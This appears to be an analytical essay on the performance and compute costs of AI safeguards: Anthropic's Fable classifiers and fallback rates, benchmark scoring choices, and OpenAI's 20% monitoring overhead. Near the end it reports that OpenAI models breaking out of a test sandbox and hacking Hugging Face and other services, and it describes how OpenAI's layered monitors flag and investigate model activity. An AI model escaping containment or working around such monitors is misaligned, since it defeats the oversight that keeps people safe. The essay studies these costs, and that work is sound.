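In the launch post, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it had put a quick and safe release ahead of precision. It warned that Fable would hand off most requests related to biology and chemistry, and that some harmless requests in other fields would also trigger the classifiers. A company selling a model has little to gain from saying this, although a reputation for caution may help it with regulators.

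Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, lists one more target, frontier AI development. (For the first two days, Anthropic limited help with this work in a way users could not see.) The card also explains that the effect of a flag depends on how the customer reaches Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers and the user gets a notice. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, Fable refuses the request unless the developer has turned on the fallback to Opus.

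That default makes a second sentence in the launch post ambiguous. Anthropic also wrote that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all", and that in those sessions Fable performs about as well as the same model without the safeguards. An API session that ends in a refusal literally involves no fallback, so it would count as unaffected. Anthropic probably meant the same thing by both sentences, but it did not define a session or say whether it counted refused API requests.

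The post attributed the 95% to "early data". Since it went out on launch day, those sessions must have taken place before the general release. Customers with early access may use a model quite differently from the public.

### From requests to sessions

If every request has the same chance p of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, then a session of n requests triggers at least once with probability:

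share of sessions affected = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that one request passes is 1 − p, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n requests pass. The middle column of the table shows the formula's results for a trigger rate of 0.5% per request. The last column gives the trigger rate per request that would affect exactly 5% of sessions.

| Requests in a session | Sessions affected if p = 0.5% | Value of p that affects 5% of sessions |
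|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 63% | 0.026% |

"Less than 5% of sessions" could describe very different classifiers. Anthropic's previous classifiers refused only 0.05% of queries, but if every session had 100 queries, that rate would affect about 5% of sessions.

With ten requests in a typical session, Anthropic could have described the same traffic as "about 0.5% of requests", and it had used queries as the base for its previous system. So sessions were probably not the most flattering base it could have chosen, unless the flagged requests were concentrated in a few very long sessions.

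An average over all sessions understates how often the safeguards trigger in the long tasks Fable is meant for. Anthropic said in the launch post that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. Suppose that 90% of sessions have 5 requests, the other 10% are automated coding jobs with 200, and each request has a 0.2% chance of triggering a classifier. The classifiers would then affect 1% of the short sessions and 33% of the long ones. The average would be 4.2%, so Anthropic could truthfully report less than 5%. But the long sessions, for which customers have the most reason to pay for Fable, would contain 82% of all requests.

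One flag can also affect more than one answer. When a classifier interrupted a task in Anthropic's own coding tests, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of it. A session would count as affected once whether the flag came on step 10 of 200, leaving nearly the whole task to the weaker model, or on the last step, where it would hardly matter.

### Who bears the cost

Anthropic published only the trigger rate, which differs from the false-positive rate because it also counts flags on real attempts at misuse. Suppose the classifiers flag 450 of 10,000 sessions and catch every harmful one. If 50 sessions were harmful, the classifiers wrongly flagged 400 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so the false-positive rate is 4.0% and 89% of the flags were mistakes. If 300 were harmful, they wrongly flagged 150 of the 9,700 harmless ones, so the false-positive rate is 1.5% and a third of the flags were mistakes.

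It is not obvious what counts as a classifier error in biology. If a classifier diverts a student's question about photosynthesis, an engineer might record no error because the question is about biology. But the student still gets the weaker model for no good reason. The launch post counts such cases as false positives, which seems right, but an internal dashboard might not.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the flags are spread across users. Suppose 4% of sessions are about biology, chemistry or security, and the classifiers flag 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be only 4.6%, but a biologist would run into the safeguards nearly every day while most users would hardly notice them.

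Security staff are in a similar position. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, argued that refusals slow defenders down during an attack, while attackers can choose a model that does not refuse. He described a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic analysis, and switching to an open-weight model delayed the response. Bianco did not name the model that refused or give refusal rates, so his example shows that false positives can hinder defenders but not how often they do. He advised organisations to track refusals on their own work, from which they would learn more than from Anthropic's average.

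There is a financial cost too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that diverted requests still count towards the customer's bill.

### What the outside tests measured

Several organisations tested Fable around its launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) had pre-release access, with Anthropic's support, and ran its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. It reported separately on office work in *Claude Fable 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives results for a suite that includes law, finance, coding and science. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) presents a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks in 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the benchmark evaluators' results for Fable. Tessl, which sells software for coding agents, compared Fable with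 Opus 4.8 on everyday coding tasks, possibly after Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

| Test | Source | Base | Diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, office work | Artificial Analysis | Tasks | 2% |
| Everyday coding | Tessl | Tasks | 2.8% |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions | Artificial Analysis | Questions | 9% |
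| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | Anthropic | Trials | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Tasks | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Calculated from scores in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Questions | About 40% |

The subject of a task seems to matter more than its length. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam triggered the classifiers more than four times as often as office tasks, even though each question is a single request and an office task takes an agent many steps. If each step of an office task had a 9% chance of a flag, a ten-step task would trigger at least one flag 61% of the time. The session formula is therefore useful for comparing short and long sessions on the same kind of work, but it can mislead when the kinds of work differ.

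Artificial Analysis kept the fallback on, so its scores mix the two models. Fable got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Opus alone got about 46%. If Opus did equally well on the diverted questions as on the others, and s is the score Fable would have had without diversions, then:

0.91 × s + 0.09 × 46 = 53

This gives 53.7, so the safeguards lower the score by about 0.7 points. That is a small performance tax for a 9% diversion rate, because Opus is a capable substitute. The tax would be larger if Fable had an unusually big lead on the diverted questions.

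### The same refusals, scored in two ways

The API refused so many of Vals AI's requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity, that the company switched on the fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published scores that count each refusal as a failure. With refusals counted as failures, the overall Vals Index fell slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92% (Vals AI's own page gives the higher score as 75.15%). On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

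The 37.6 points lost on GPQA are the refused questions that Opus answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least 38% of the questions, or about 40% if Opus answered 93% of the refused ones correctly. The index fell by only 0.22 points because GPQA had almost no weight in it. Counting refusals as failures can only lower a score, so if GPQA had carried even 1% of the weight, the index would have fallen by at least 0.38 points.

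Both GPQA scores are correct, 55.56% for developers who leave the API on its default setting and 93.18% for those who switch on the fallback. But falling back to Opus appears to lose little on GPQA because the best models already answer nearly all of its questions correctly. Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to stop reporting it. A biologist working on an unsolved problem could lose much more from the switch.

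Tessl took a third approach and left refusals out of its averages. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable averaged 92.9 and Opus 92.0. Fable refused another 26 tasks that Opus completed. If those refusals scored zero and Opus averaged 92.0 on the same tasks, Fable's average would fall to 90.3, putting it 1.7 points behind Opus instead of 0.9 ahead. Tessl disclosed the exclusion and warned that it affected the comparison.

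### Diverted tasks may be harder or easier

The Batch reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks it completed by itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus. The 5.2-point difference is not the performance tax, because the two groups contained different tasks. If the diverted tasks were harder, Fable would have done worse on them anyway, and if they were easier, the true tax is larger than 5.2 points. Measuring it would require running the same tasks with and without the safeguards.

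The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had the lower pass rate, the overall rate would be 21.0%, but the article gives 22.0%. The evaluators may have counted partly diverted tasks differently in the two calculations, so the 35% is best treated as approximate.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to count the diversions and find out which model had done the work. Anyone who didn't would have credited Fable with some of Opus's answers.

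### Tests that the data-retention rule prevented

Anthropic requires customers to let it keep all Fable traffic for 30 days. In the launch post, Anthropic said this would help it detect new attacks and reduce false positives, and promised not to train models on the data. It also said it would log all human access and delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

This was not enough for ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract reasoning puzzles, some of them private. A leaked puzzle could enter a model's training data and make later scores meaningless, so ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree to retain nothing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable and offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

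Whatever its purpose, the retention rule hinders independent checks, especially those using private tests, which a model is least likely to have seen in training. The rule seems unlikely to be a way of hiding a bad trigger rate, because ARC Prize's abstract puzzles have little to do with biology or hacking and would probably have caused few diversions. Retention is also a drawback for customers with confidential data, and no trigger rate accounts for that.

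### Can the company and the testers both be right?

Anthropic's figure and the 8% from Artificial Analysis measure different things, although The Decoder presented them as if one cast doubt on the other. Anthropic averaged over its customers' sessions, while Artificial Analysis averaged over a collection of tests in which difficult science questions are much more common than in everyday use. Most of the diversions Artificial Analysis recorded came from those questions. On work closer to what ordinary customers do, Artificial Analysis and Tessl both found rates below 5%. If nine-tenths of sessions were like office work and triggered the safeguards 2% of the time, and the remaining tenth were about science and security and triggered them 30% of the time, the average would be 4.8%.

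The outside tests are compatible with Anthropic's claim but cannot confirm it, because only the company can see its traffic. Grossman's argument about sellers who can be vague but cannot lie suggests that "less than 5%" means just under 5%, since a company with a rate of 2% would have reason to say so. But Anthropic may also have wanted some margin in case the public triggered the classifiers more often than the early users did.

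There are still signs of favourable selection. In the launch post, which most customers would read, Anthropic gave one average and no rates for separate fields or long tasks. The 20.9% rate on Terminal-Bench appeared only in a system card of more than 300 pages. Anthropic also declined to report a separate Fable score there for ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its cyber classifiers block such tasks. The launch post gave biologists fair warning, but a programmer could easily have taken 5% as a guide to coding work and been surprised by how often the model changed partway through a job.

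On balance, the figure looks honest, but its presentation looks somewhat shaded. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were too strict, published less flattering numbers of its own, and gave early access to a tester that reported a higher rate on launch day. It also counted sessions rather than requests, which probably made the number larger. But it averaged over all sessions, which gave a small number for a safeguard that heavily affects a few professions.

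The figure also dates from before Anthropic withdrew Fable and re-released it with added safeguards. Mercor, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, found that the added safeguards lowered Fable's score on a software engineering test. A more useful disclosure would give the trigger rate by field and by session length, and estimate how many flags were mistakes. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic, partly to find false positives, so it should be able to produce these figures.

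## Claude Fable and Mythos: one model with and without safeguards

Outside testers could count Fable 5's diversions because Anthropic marked each one, but at launch one safeguard was unmarked. When this safeguard detected a request about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable still answered, but with what Anthropic called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, adding that the interventions were "not visible to the user". It estimated that they would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

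If "traffic" means requests, that is three in every 10,000. But very few people ask for this kind of help. If requests about frontier AI development made up 0.1% of the total, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of the answers to them.

Anthropic replaced the paragraph on 11 June and recorded the change in the card's changelog. The revised section omits the 0.03% estimate, so anyone checking it now has to rely on press reports or saved copies.

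### Reasons and reversal

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might lack matching safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a classifier would also stop people who ignore the terms. It explained the secrecy in a separate statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly "with very few false positives".

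Within two days of the launch, Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as a result. An estimate of the tax that counted only affected requests could therefore have risen after the change, even though most of the critics had asked for it.

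Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. There are both safety and commercial reasons to adopt this safeguard, so its existence isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

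The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor objected that outsiders could no longer trust their own tests of the model. A tester who saw a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable lacked the ability or Anthropic had limited it. The effect on a broad benchmark would have been tiny, since the score could fall by at most 0.03 points if 0.03% of the questions triggered the safeguard. But the safeguard might have affected most of the questions on a benchmark of AI research tasks, which people use to judge how much AI could accelerate its own development. Testers also had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the safeguard covered, so they could not be sure which of their tests it affected.

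### Does a cost count as disclosed if users cannot see it?

Anthropic published the policy and an estimate of its reach before anyone had discovered it. A company trying to deceive people would have left both out. Critics found the paragraph within hours, even though it was deep in a long document.

But customers could not use this information. Grossman's argument for voluntary disclosure depends on buyers being able to check a claim after the sale. Even a customer who had read all 319 pages had no way to tell which answers Anthropic had weakened or to report a mistake. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), promised nearly full performance in sessions without a fallback, which included sessions with an invisibly weakened answer. Such cases made up 0.03% of traffic, too little to make the promise misleading for most people.

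Anthropic disclosed the policy but not what any particular user lost because of it. It does well on correcting itself when challenged, though the correction took a public outcry, which was possible only because Anthropic had published the paragraph disclosing the policy.

### The July return and a score of 25.9

In July, Fable 5 returned from a suspension with added safeguards, and users complained that it had become less capable. Its debugging score on BridgeBench, a coding benchmark run by an outside firm, had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, which seemed to confirm the complaints. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, explains that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while Fable itself had not changed. Debugging is likely to trigger the classifier because looking for a fault in code resembles looking for a security hole.

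A switch to Opus would not normally cost 60 points, though. Assume that the score is an average out of 100 over the same tasks, and that Fable did as well as before on the tasks it kept. Then:

fall in score = share of tasks diverted × (Fable's old score on them − new score on them)

The score fell by 60.3 points, which is possible only if the diverted tasks now averaged about 30 or less, whatever share of tasks the classifier diverted. Opus 4.8 usually does much better than that at programming, and it nearly matched Fable in Tessl's coding tests, so most of the diverted tasks probably scored zero because the API refused them, as it does by default. If they all scored zero and were otherwise typical, the classifier blocked 70% of the tasks.

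For a developer who left the API on its default setting, 25.9 would then be a fair score. It would be far too low for someone using Anthropic's own apps, where Opus answers instead. If Opus would have scored 80 on the blocked tasks, the score in the app would be:

0.3 × 86.2 + 0.7 × 80 = 81.9

The performance tax would be 4.3 points for the app user and 60.3 for the developer, with the same model and the same classifier.

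A firm that runs benchmarks gains attention from a dramatic result, and a 4-point decline would have attracted little. Nothing suggests that the firm invented its figure, and the rerun was useful to customers, who could see that Fable had become worse at something but didn't know why. But the figure covers only one category of task in which the safeguard was unusually active. It is a poor guide to Fable's general performance, just as Anthropic's average over all sessions is a poor guide to a security engineer's experience.

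### The September pair: 60.9% and 55.8%

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic published a separate score for each on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. It also gave rounded scores for the previous pair of models.

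| Version | Mythos | Fable | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 | 7% |
| 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 | 8.4% |

Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a loss of 5.1 points, or 8.4% of Mythos 5.1's score. A customer choosing between models might instead compare the loss with Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5, Anthropic's next model down, which scored 52.3%. Mythos 5.1 led Opus 5 by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 led it by only 3.5, so by that measure the safeguards removed 59% of the lead.

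In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to "the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Anthropic thereby admitted that at least some of the interventions were mistakes. The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test before improving the safeguards. If so, the 5.1-point gap overstates the loss in the released product. paddo concludes that none of the tasks involved cybersecurity. That may be right, but Anthropic's list of subjects gives only examples, so it doesn't prove this.

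Could the gap be chance? Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1, and gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. Those match what one gets by treating every run as an independent coin toss:

standard error of the difference = √(0.609 × 0.391 ÷ 660 + 0.558 × 0.442 ÷ 990) = 2.5 points

The 95% interval for the loss is then about 0.3 to 9.9 points. It just excludes zero, which supports paddo's remark that the gap is real, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The interval is probably somewhat too wide for these 66 tasks, because both models attempted the same tasks, some of which are reliably easy or hard. It also leaves out the uncertainty in applying the result to other tasks.

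The gap for version 5 is weaker evidence. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard scores the guarded Fable 5 at 44.5%, nearly the same as Mythos 5's 45%. Anthropic's lower figure for Fable 5, 42.0%, makes the old safeguards look worse but also makes the improvement from version 5 to 5.1 look larger. On a related science benchmark, Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 was higher than the leaderboard's, so there is no sign of a consistent bias.

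If the loss did grow between versions, the main model's improvement could explain it without any drop in the classifiers' accuracy. The main model's score rose by 16 points while cybersecurity flags still sent tasks to Opus 4.8, so each diversion lost more points. Anthropic did not publish the share of Terminal-Bench runs that its safeguards diverted in September. The share must have been at least 5.1%, because a diverted run can lose no more than its whole score. It would be about 16% if Mythos would have passed 61% of those runs and Opus 4.8 only 30%.

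### One number for two models

Terminal-Bench is the only one of the 14 rows in Anthropic's summary table with separate scores for Fable and Mythos. The other rows give a single number under the joint heading "Fable 5.1/Mythos 5.1". Anthropic ran some of those tests only on Fable, with the safeguards active, so a single number doesn't show that the safeguards made no difference, though readers could easily take it that way. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, any task that triggered the safeguards scored zero. The 77.9% in the table is therefore right for a Fable customer but may be too low for Mythos.

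How diverted tasks are scored can also distort comparisons between generations. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.05% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Flagged tasks counted as zero for Fable 5, while another Claude model completed them for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the change in scoring. Anthropic disclosed this in the caption to a chart about OSWorld, where few readers interested in AutomationBench would look.

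In other places Anthropic's choices made Fable look worse. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of office and business software, it ran Fable 5.1 with safeguards and the comparison models without them. Fable scored 77.8%, behind Opus 5 at 80.6%. The safeguards diverted 11 of Fable's 324 attempts and ended another four, which counted as failures. Even if all four had succeeded, Fable would have scored only 79.0%. A company trying to hide the alignment tax would be unlikely to put its own flagship model at this disadvantage.

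In long tasks, the fallback rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per episode or per turn. In its multi-agent ProgramBench tests, Anthropic reports that a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes, but under 1% of all turns. If each turn had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 72% of 250-turn episodes would trigger them at least once. Anthropic gave both percentages in the same sentence, as an honest publisher should.

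### Where Anthropic published only the Mythos score

The card gives life sciences scores for Mythos 5.1 but not for Fable 5.1. Fable's safeguards intervene most in these subjects, so the missing scores would probably have shown some of the largest losses.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 still allow an estimate of the loss for users who have the fallback, because flagged biology requests now go to that model. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on seven of the ten life-science measures, by 1.3 to 9.1 points, and lost on three, by 1.1 to 7.7. If Fable had passed every question to Opus 5, and Opus 5 had answered as it did in these tests, users would have got better results on those three measures but lost 1.4 points on average across all ten.

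This estimate does not account for Opus 5's own safeguards and would not apply to developers whose requests the API refuses. Benchmark questions also may not test what a biologist most needs from the stronger model. But the estimate shows that Anthropic can reduce the performance tax by improving the fallback, even if the classifiers make as many mistakes as before.

### What "60% fewer" false positives means

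Anthropic claimed that version 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. It also said that the biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless questions. paddo, who lists these claims, describes them as Anthropic's own count. Anthropic was more cautious in the system card, where it wrote that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

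A percentage reduction is hard to use without a starting rate. A 60% reduction would leave 2% of sessions wrongly affected by the safeguards for a customer who started at 5%, and 8% for one who started at 20%. Interventions per session can also fall by a larger percentage than the share of sessions affected. If interventions occur at random and fall from an average of 1 per session to 0.4, the share of sessions with at least one falls from 63% to 33%, a reduction of 48%.

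The definition of a false positive also seems to have changed. In the June launch post, Anthropic counted harmless biology questions as false positives even when the classifier was working as designed. In September, it defined false positives in cybersecurity as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", and said it would keep blocking some harmless uses as a precaution. Those deliberate blocks don't count under the September definition, so the number of false positives could fall by 60% while the number of harmless requests blocked fell by less.

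Some of the reduction in interventions may also come from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, so it no longer diverts requests that Fable 5 was meant to catch. This benefits programmers, but it doesn't mean the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

Anthropic wrote in the card that it was releasing Fable 5.1 with "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5. The claimed 85% reduction for biology fits that statement only if most of the improvement came before version 5.1. It may have, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes an announcement of an earlier update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives". If so, customers who compare version 5.1 with the updated Fable 5 should not expect another 85% reduction.

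### Following the pair to version 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, again describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (down from $10 and $50 in June), so customers pay nothing extra for the safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long review of the new system card, calls both versions Mythos unless their performance differs importantly. That is convenient for describing what the model can do, but most customers can only buy Fable.

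The September loss of 5.1 points can't be assumed to hold for version 5.2, because the tax depends on how often the safeguards trigger and how much worse the fallback performs than the main model, and either may have changed. The 60% and 85% reductions don't carry over either, because they compare version 5.1 with Fable 5. Anyone reporting a new pair of scores would also need to report how often tasks were diverted and whether diverted tasks scored zero.

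One result in Mowshowitz's review suggests that the fallback's disadvantage could be larger in open-ended research than on benchmarks. In an exercise to assess biological risk, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, the safeguards exist partly to withhold this kind of help, so some of the difference would be intended.

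Anthropic has also expanded the programmes through which cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations can apply for Mythos. The people who lose most from Fable's safeguards are the most likely to qualify. If many of them switch, the average alignment tax on real work will fall, although the benchmark gap between Fable and Mythos would not change. They would have to apply and wait, however, and some would not qualify. When version 5.1 came out, paddo noted, the life-sciences programme accepted only US organisations.

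### What the pair measures and what it leaves out

The Fable and Mythos scores are the best evidence so far of how much a commercial model's safeguards reduce its performance. Most other comparisons change several things at once. InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 in helpfulness training as well as safety, and outside tests of Fable compared it with different models or with itself on another date. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, and the same company tested both on the same tasks, so the safeguards are the obvious explanation for any gap too large to be chance.

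Outsiders mostly cannot repeat the comparison, because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos. In June, *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reported that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available. Outsiders can use Terminal-Bench's leaderboard to check Fable's score, but they would also need an independent score for Mythos to check the alignment tax.

The scores also omit the classifiers' computing power, the cost of developing them, and any delay in release. Anthropic at first considered models of this class too dangerous for general release. It gave a few organisations a preview of Mythos in early April 2026 and released Fable to the public in June. Part of those two months was a time-to-deployment tax, though Anthropic may have needed some of that time for other work.

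The safeguards can even reduce safety in another respect. paddo points to Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In the test with the stronger attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and that model's responses accounted for every successful attack. None of Fable 5.1's own 2,826 responses led to one. The classifier may have sent the fallback the most dangerous attempts, so the comparison is not quite fair to it. But Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly less well than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

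The comparison's largest omission is the safety training that both versions share. If that training lowered the underlying model's score by 4 points, Mythos and Fable would both score 4 points lower, and the gap between them would still be 5.1. Mythos also has some safeguards of its own, although Anthropic describes it in one part of the card as having "no safeguards" and in others as having more permissive ones. The 5.1 points are therefore the loss from adding Fable's safeguards to a model that already has some protection.

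Anthropic could measure more of the total alignment tax. It already makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the usual safeguards, for safety research, and used one to test how well Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. Adding a column for that version to the summary table would help distinguish the loss caused by safety training from the loss caused by the classifiers.

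## OpenAI's estimate of 20% for monitoring its models

Fable's classifiers are meant to stop customers from misusing a finished model. In August 2026 OpenAI gave an estimate for a different safeguard, meant to stop a model from doing damage on its own while the company is still training and testing it.

A month earlier, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills had broken out of their sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also hacked four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached "Critical", a level of cybersecurity risk at which OpenAI's own rules call for extra safeguards. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the July breach.

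OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.) OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, using compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This figure is unrelated to the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.

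### What the compute goes on

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers any inference with tools.

Like Anthropic's newer classifiers, the system starts with a cheap check on everything. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage. These examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the whole sequence of events. If the detectors add as little compute as Anthropic's probes do, nearly all of the 20% goes on the investigators, and the cost formula for Anthropic's two-stage design reduces to:

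overhead ≈ flagged share × (compute to investigate an activity ÷ compute to produce it)

If an investigation uses twice as much compute as the activity it examines, a 20% overhead means the detectors flag 10% of the activity. If it uses ten times as much, they flag 2%. The August post gives neither the compute used per investigation nor the share of activity flagged. OpenAI could halve the overhead by setting the detectors to flag half as much, but the system would probably miss more.

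OpenAI added that the cost "varies substantially" between workloads, without giving a range. Hacking tests presumably set off the detectors far more often than mathematics problems do. If one workload uses 80% of the monitored compute and has an overhead of 5%, and another uses the remaining 20% and has an overhead of 80%, the overhead on all the monitored compute is 20%. The simple average of the two workloads is 42.5%, and neither figure is close to the overhead of either workload.

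OpenAI promised more detail and published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. By then the monitoring system had four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response followed them. The 20% estimate dates from August, when OpenAI was still moving workloads into its new research environment, so it may not apply to the October system.

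### From monitored inference to a whole training run

The base of the 20% is narrower than it looks. In reinforcement learning, only the model's attempts at tasks count as inference. The developer uses further compute to adjust the model's parameters, and monitoring adds nothing to that part. Some attempts may also involve no tools and fall outside the rule. For a whole run:

overhead = inference share × monitored share × 20%

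If inference makes up 70% of a run's compute and the system monitors half of that inference, the overhead is 0.7 × 0.5 × 20% = 7%. All the inputs in the table are illustrative because OpenAI's post does not include the real ones.

| Inference as a share of the run's compute | Share of that inference monitored | Overhead for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 7% |
| 70% | 100% | 14% |
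| 90% | 100% | 18% |

The overhead is even lower as a share of the company's total compute, because OpenAI also uses compute to serve customers and pretrain models. If monitored inference made up a tenth of the total, monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's compute use.

Some press coverage misstated what the 20% was a percentage of. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly gives the figure as relative to the monitored workloads, but then describes it as dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other models. Even a cluster that ran only monitored inference would use just a sixth of its compute for monitoring, because 20 units of monitoring are added to every 100 units of inference, for a total of 120. In the 7% example, the share would be about a fifteenth. OpenAI is hardly to blame for the error, since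 it stated what the figure was relative to in the same sentence.

### What lies outside the figure

The two-week pause and the delay to the largest run are both time-to-deployment taxes in Leike's sense, and the 20% estimate includes neither. Two weeks would add 17% to a twelve-week training schedule, for example, but OpenAI did not say how long its schedules are. It also did not say on 18 August when the largest run would start. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which has a section on resuming frontier training.

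OpenAI also rebuilt the systems it uses to train and test models. It cut risky workloads off from the internet, removed shared services that an intruder could exploit, and later had its strongest models look for ways to escape the systems. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

The 20% estimate also omits staff time. Engineers did the rebuilding, and people from the safety, security and research teams have to answer the most serious alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a false alarm can interrupt a run as well as take up staff time. An earlier monitor for long-running models had the same drawback. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described the first version of that monitor as deliberately conservative and said it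 was still tuning the system to interrupt less.

### Where the paused compute went

Some restricted chips were still in use during the pause, so treating them all as idle would overestimate it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tight restrictions, and that the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. From then until 6 August, most of the compute used for Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures. That compute was also used for safety, and the 20% estimate does not include it.

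The next round of restrictions, on 7 August, had a different effect. In the following week the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages are enough to work out the proportions:

0.172 × other models' compute = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra's compute

Other models must have had about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra before the restrictions. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the total fell by only 2% because the researchers used the chips for other work. For that week, at least, the main losses were the delay to Astra and any value lost by replacing the work OpenAI wanted to do with other work, which a chart of chip use can't measure.

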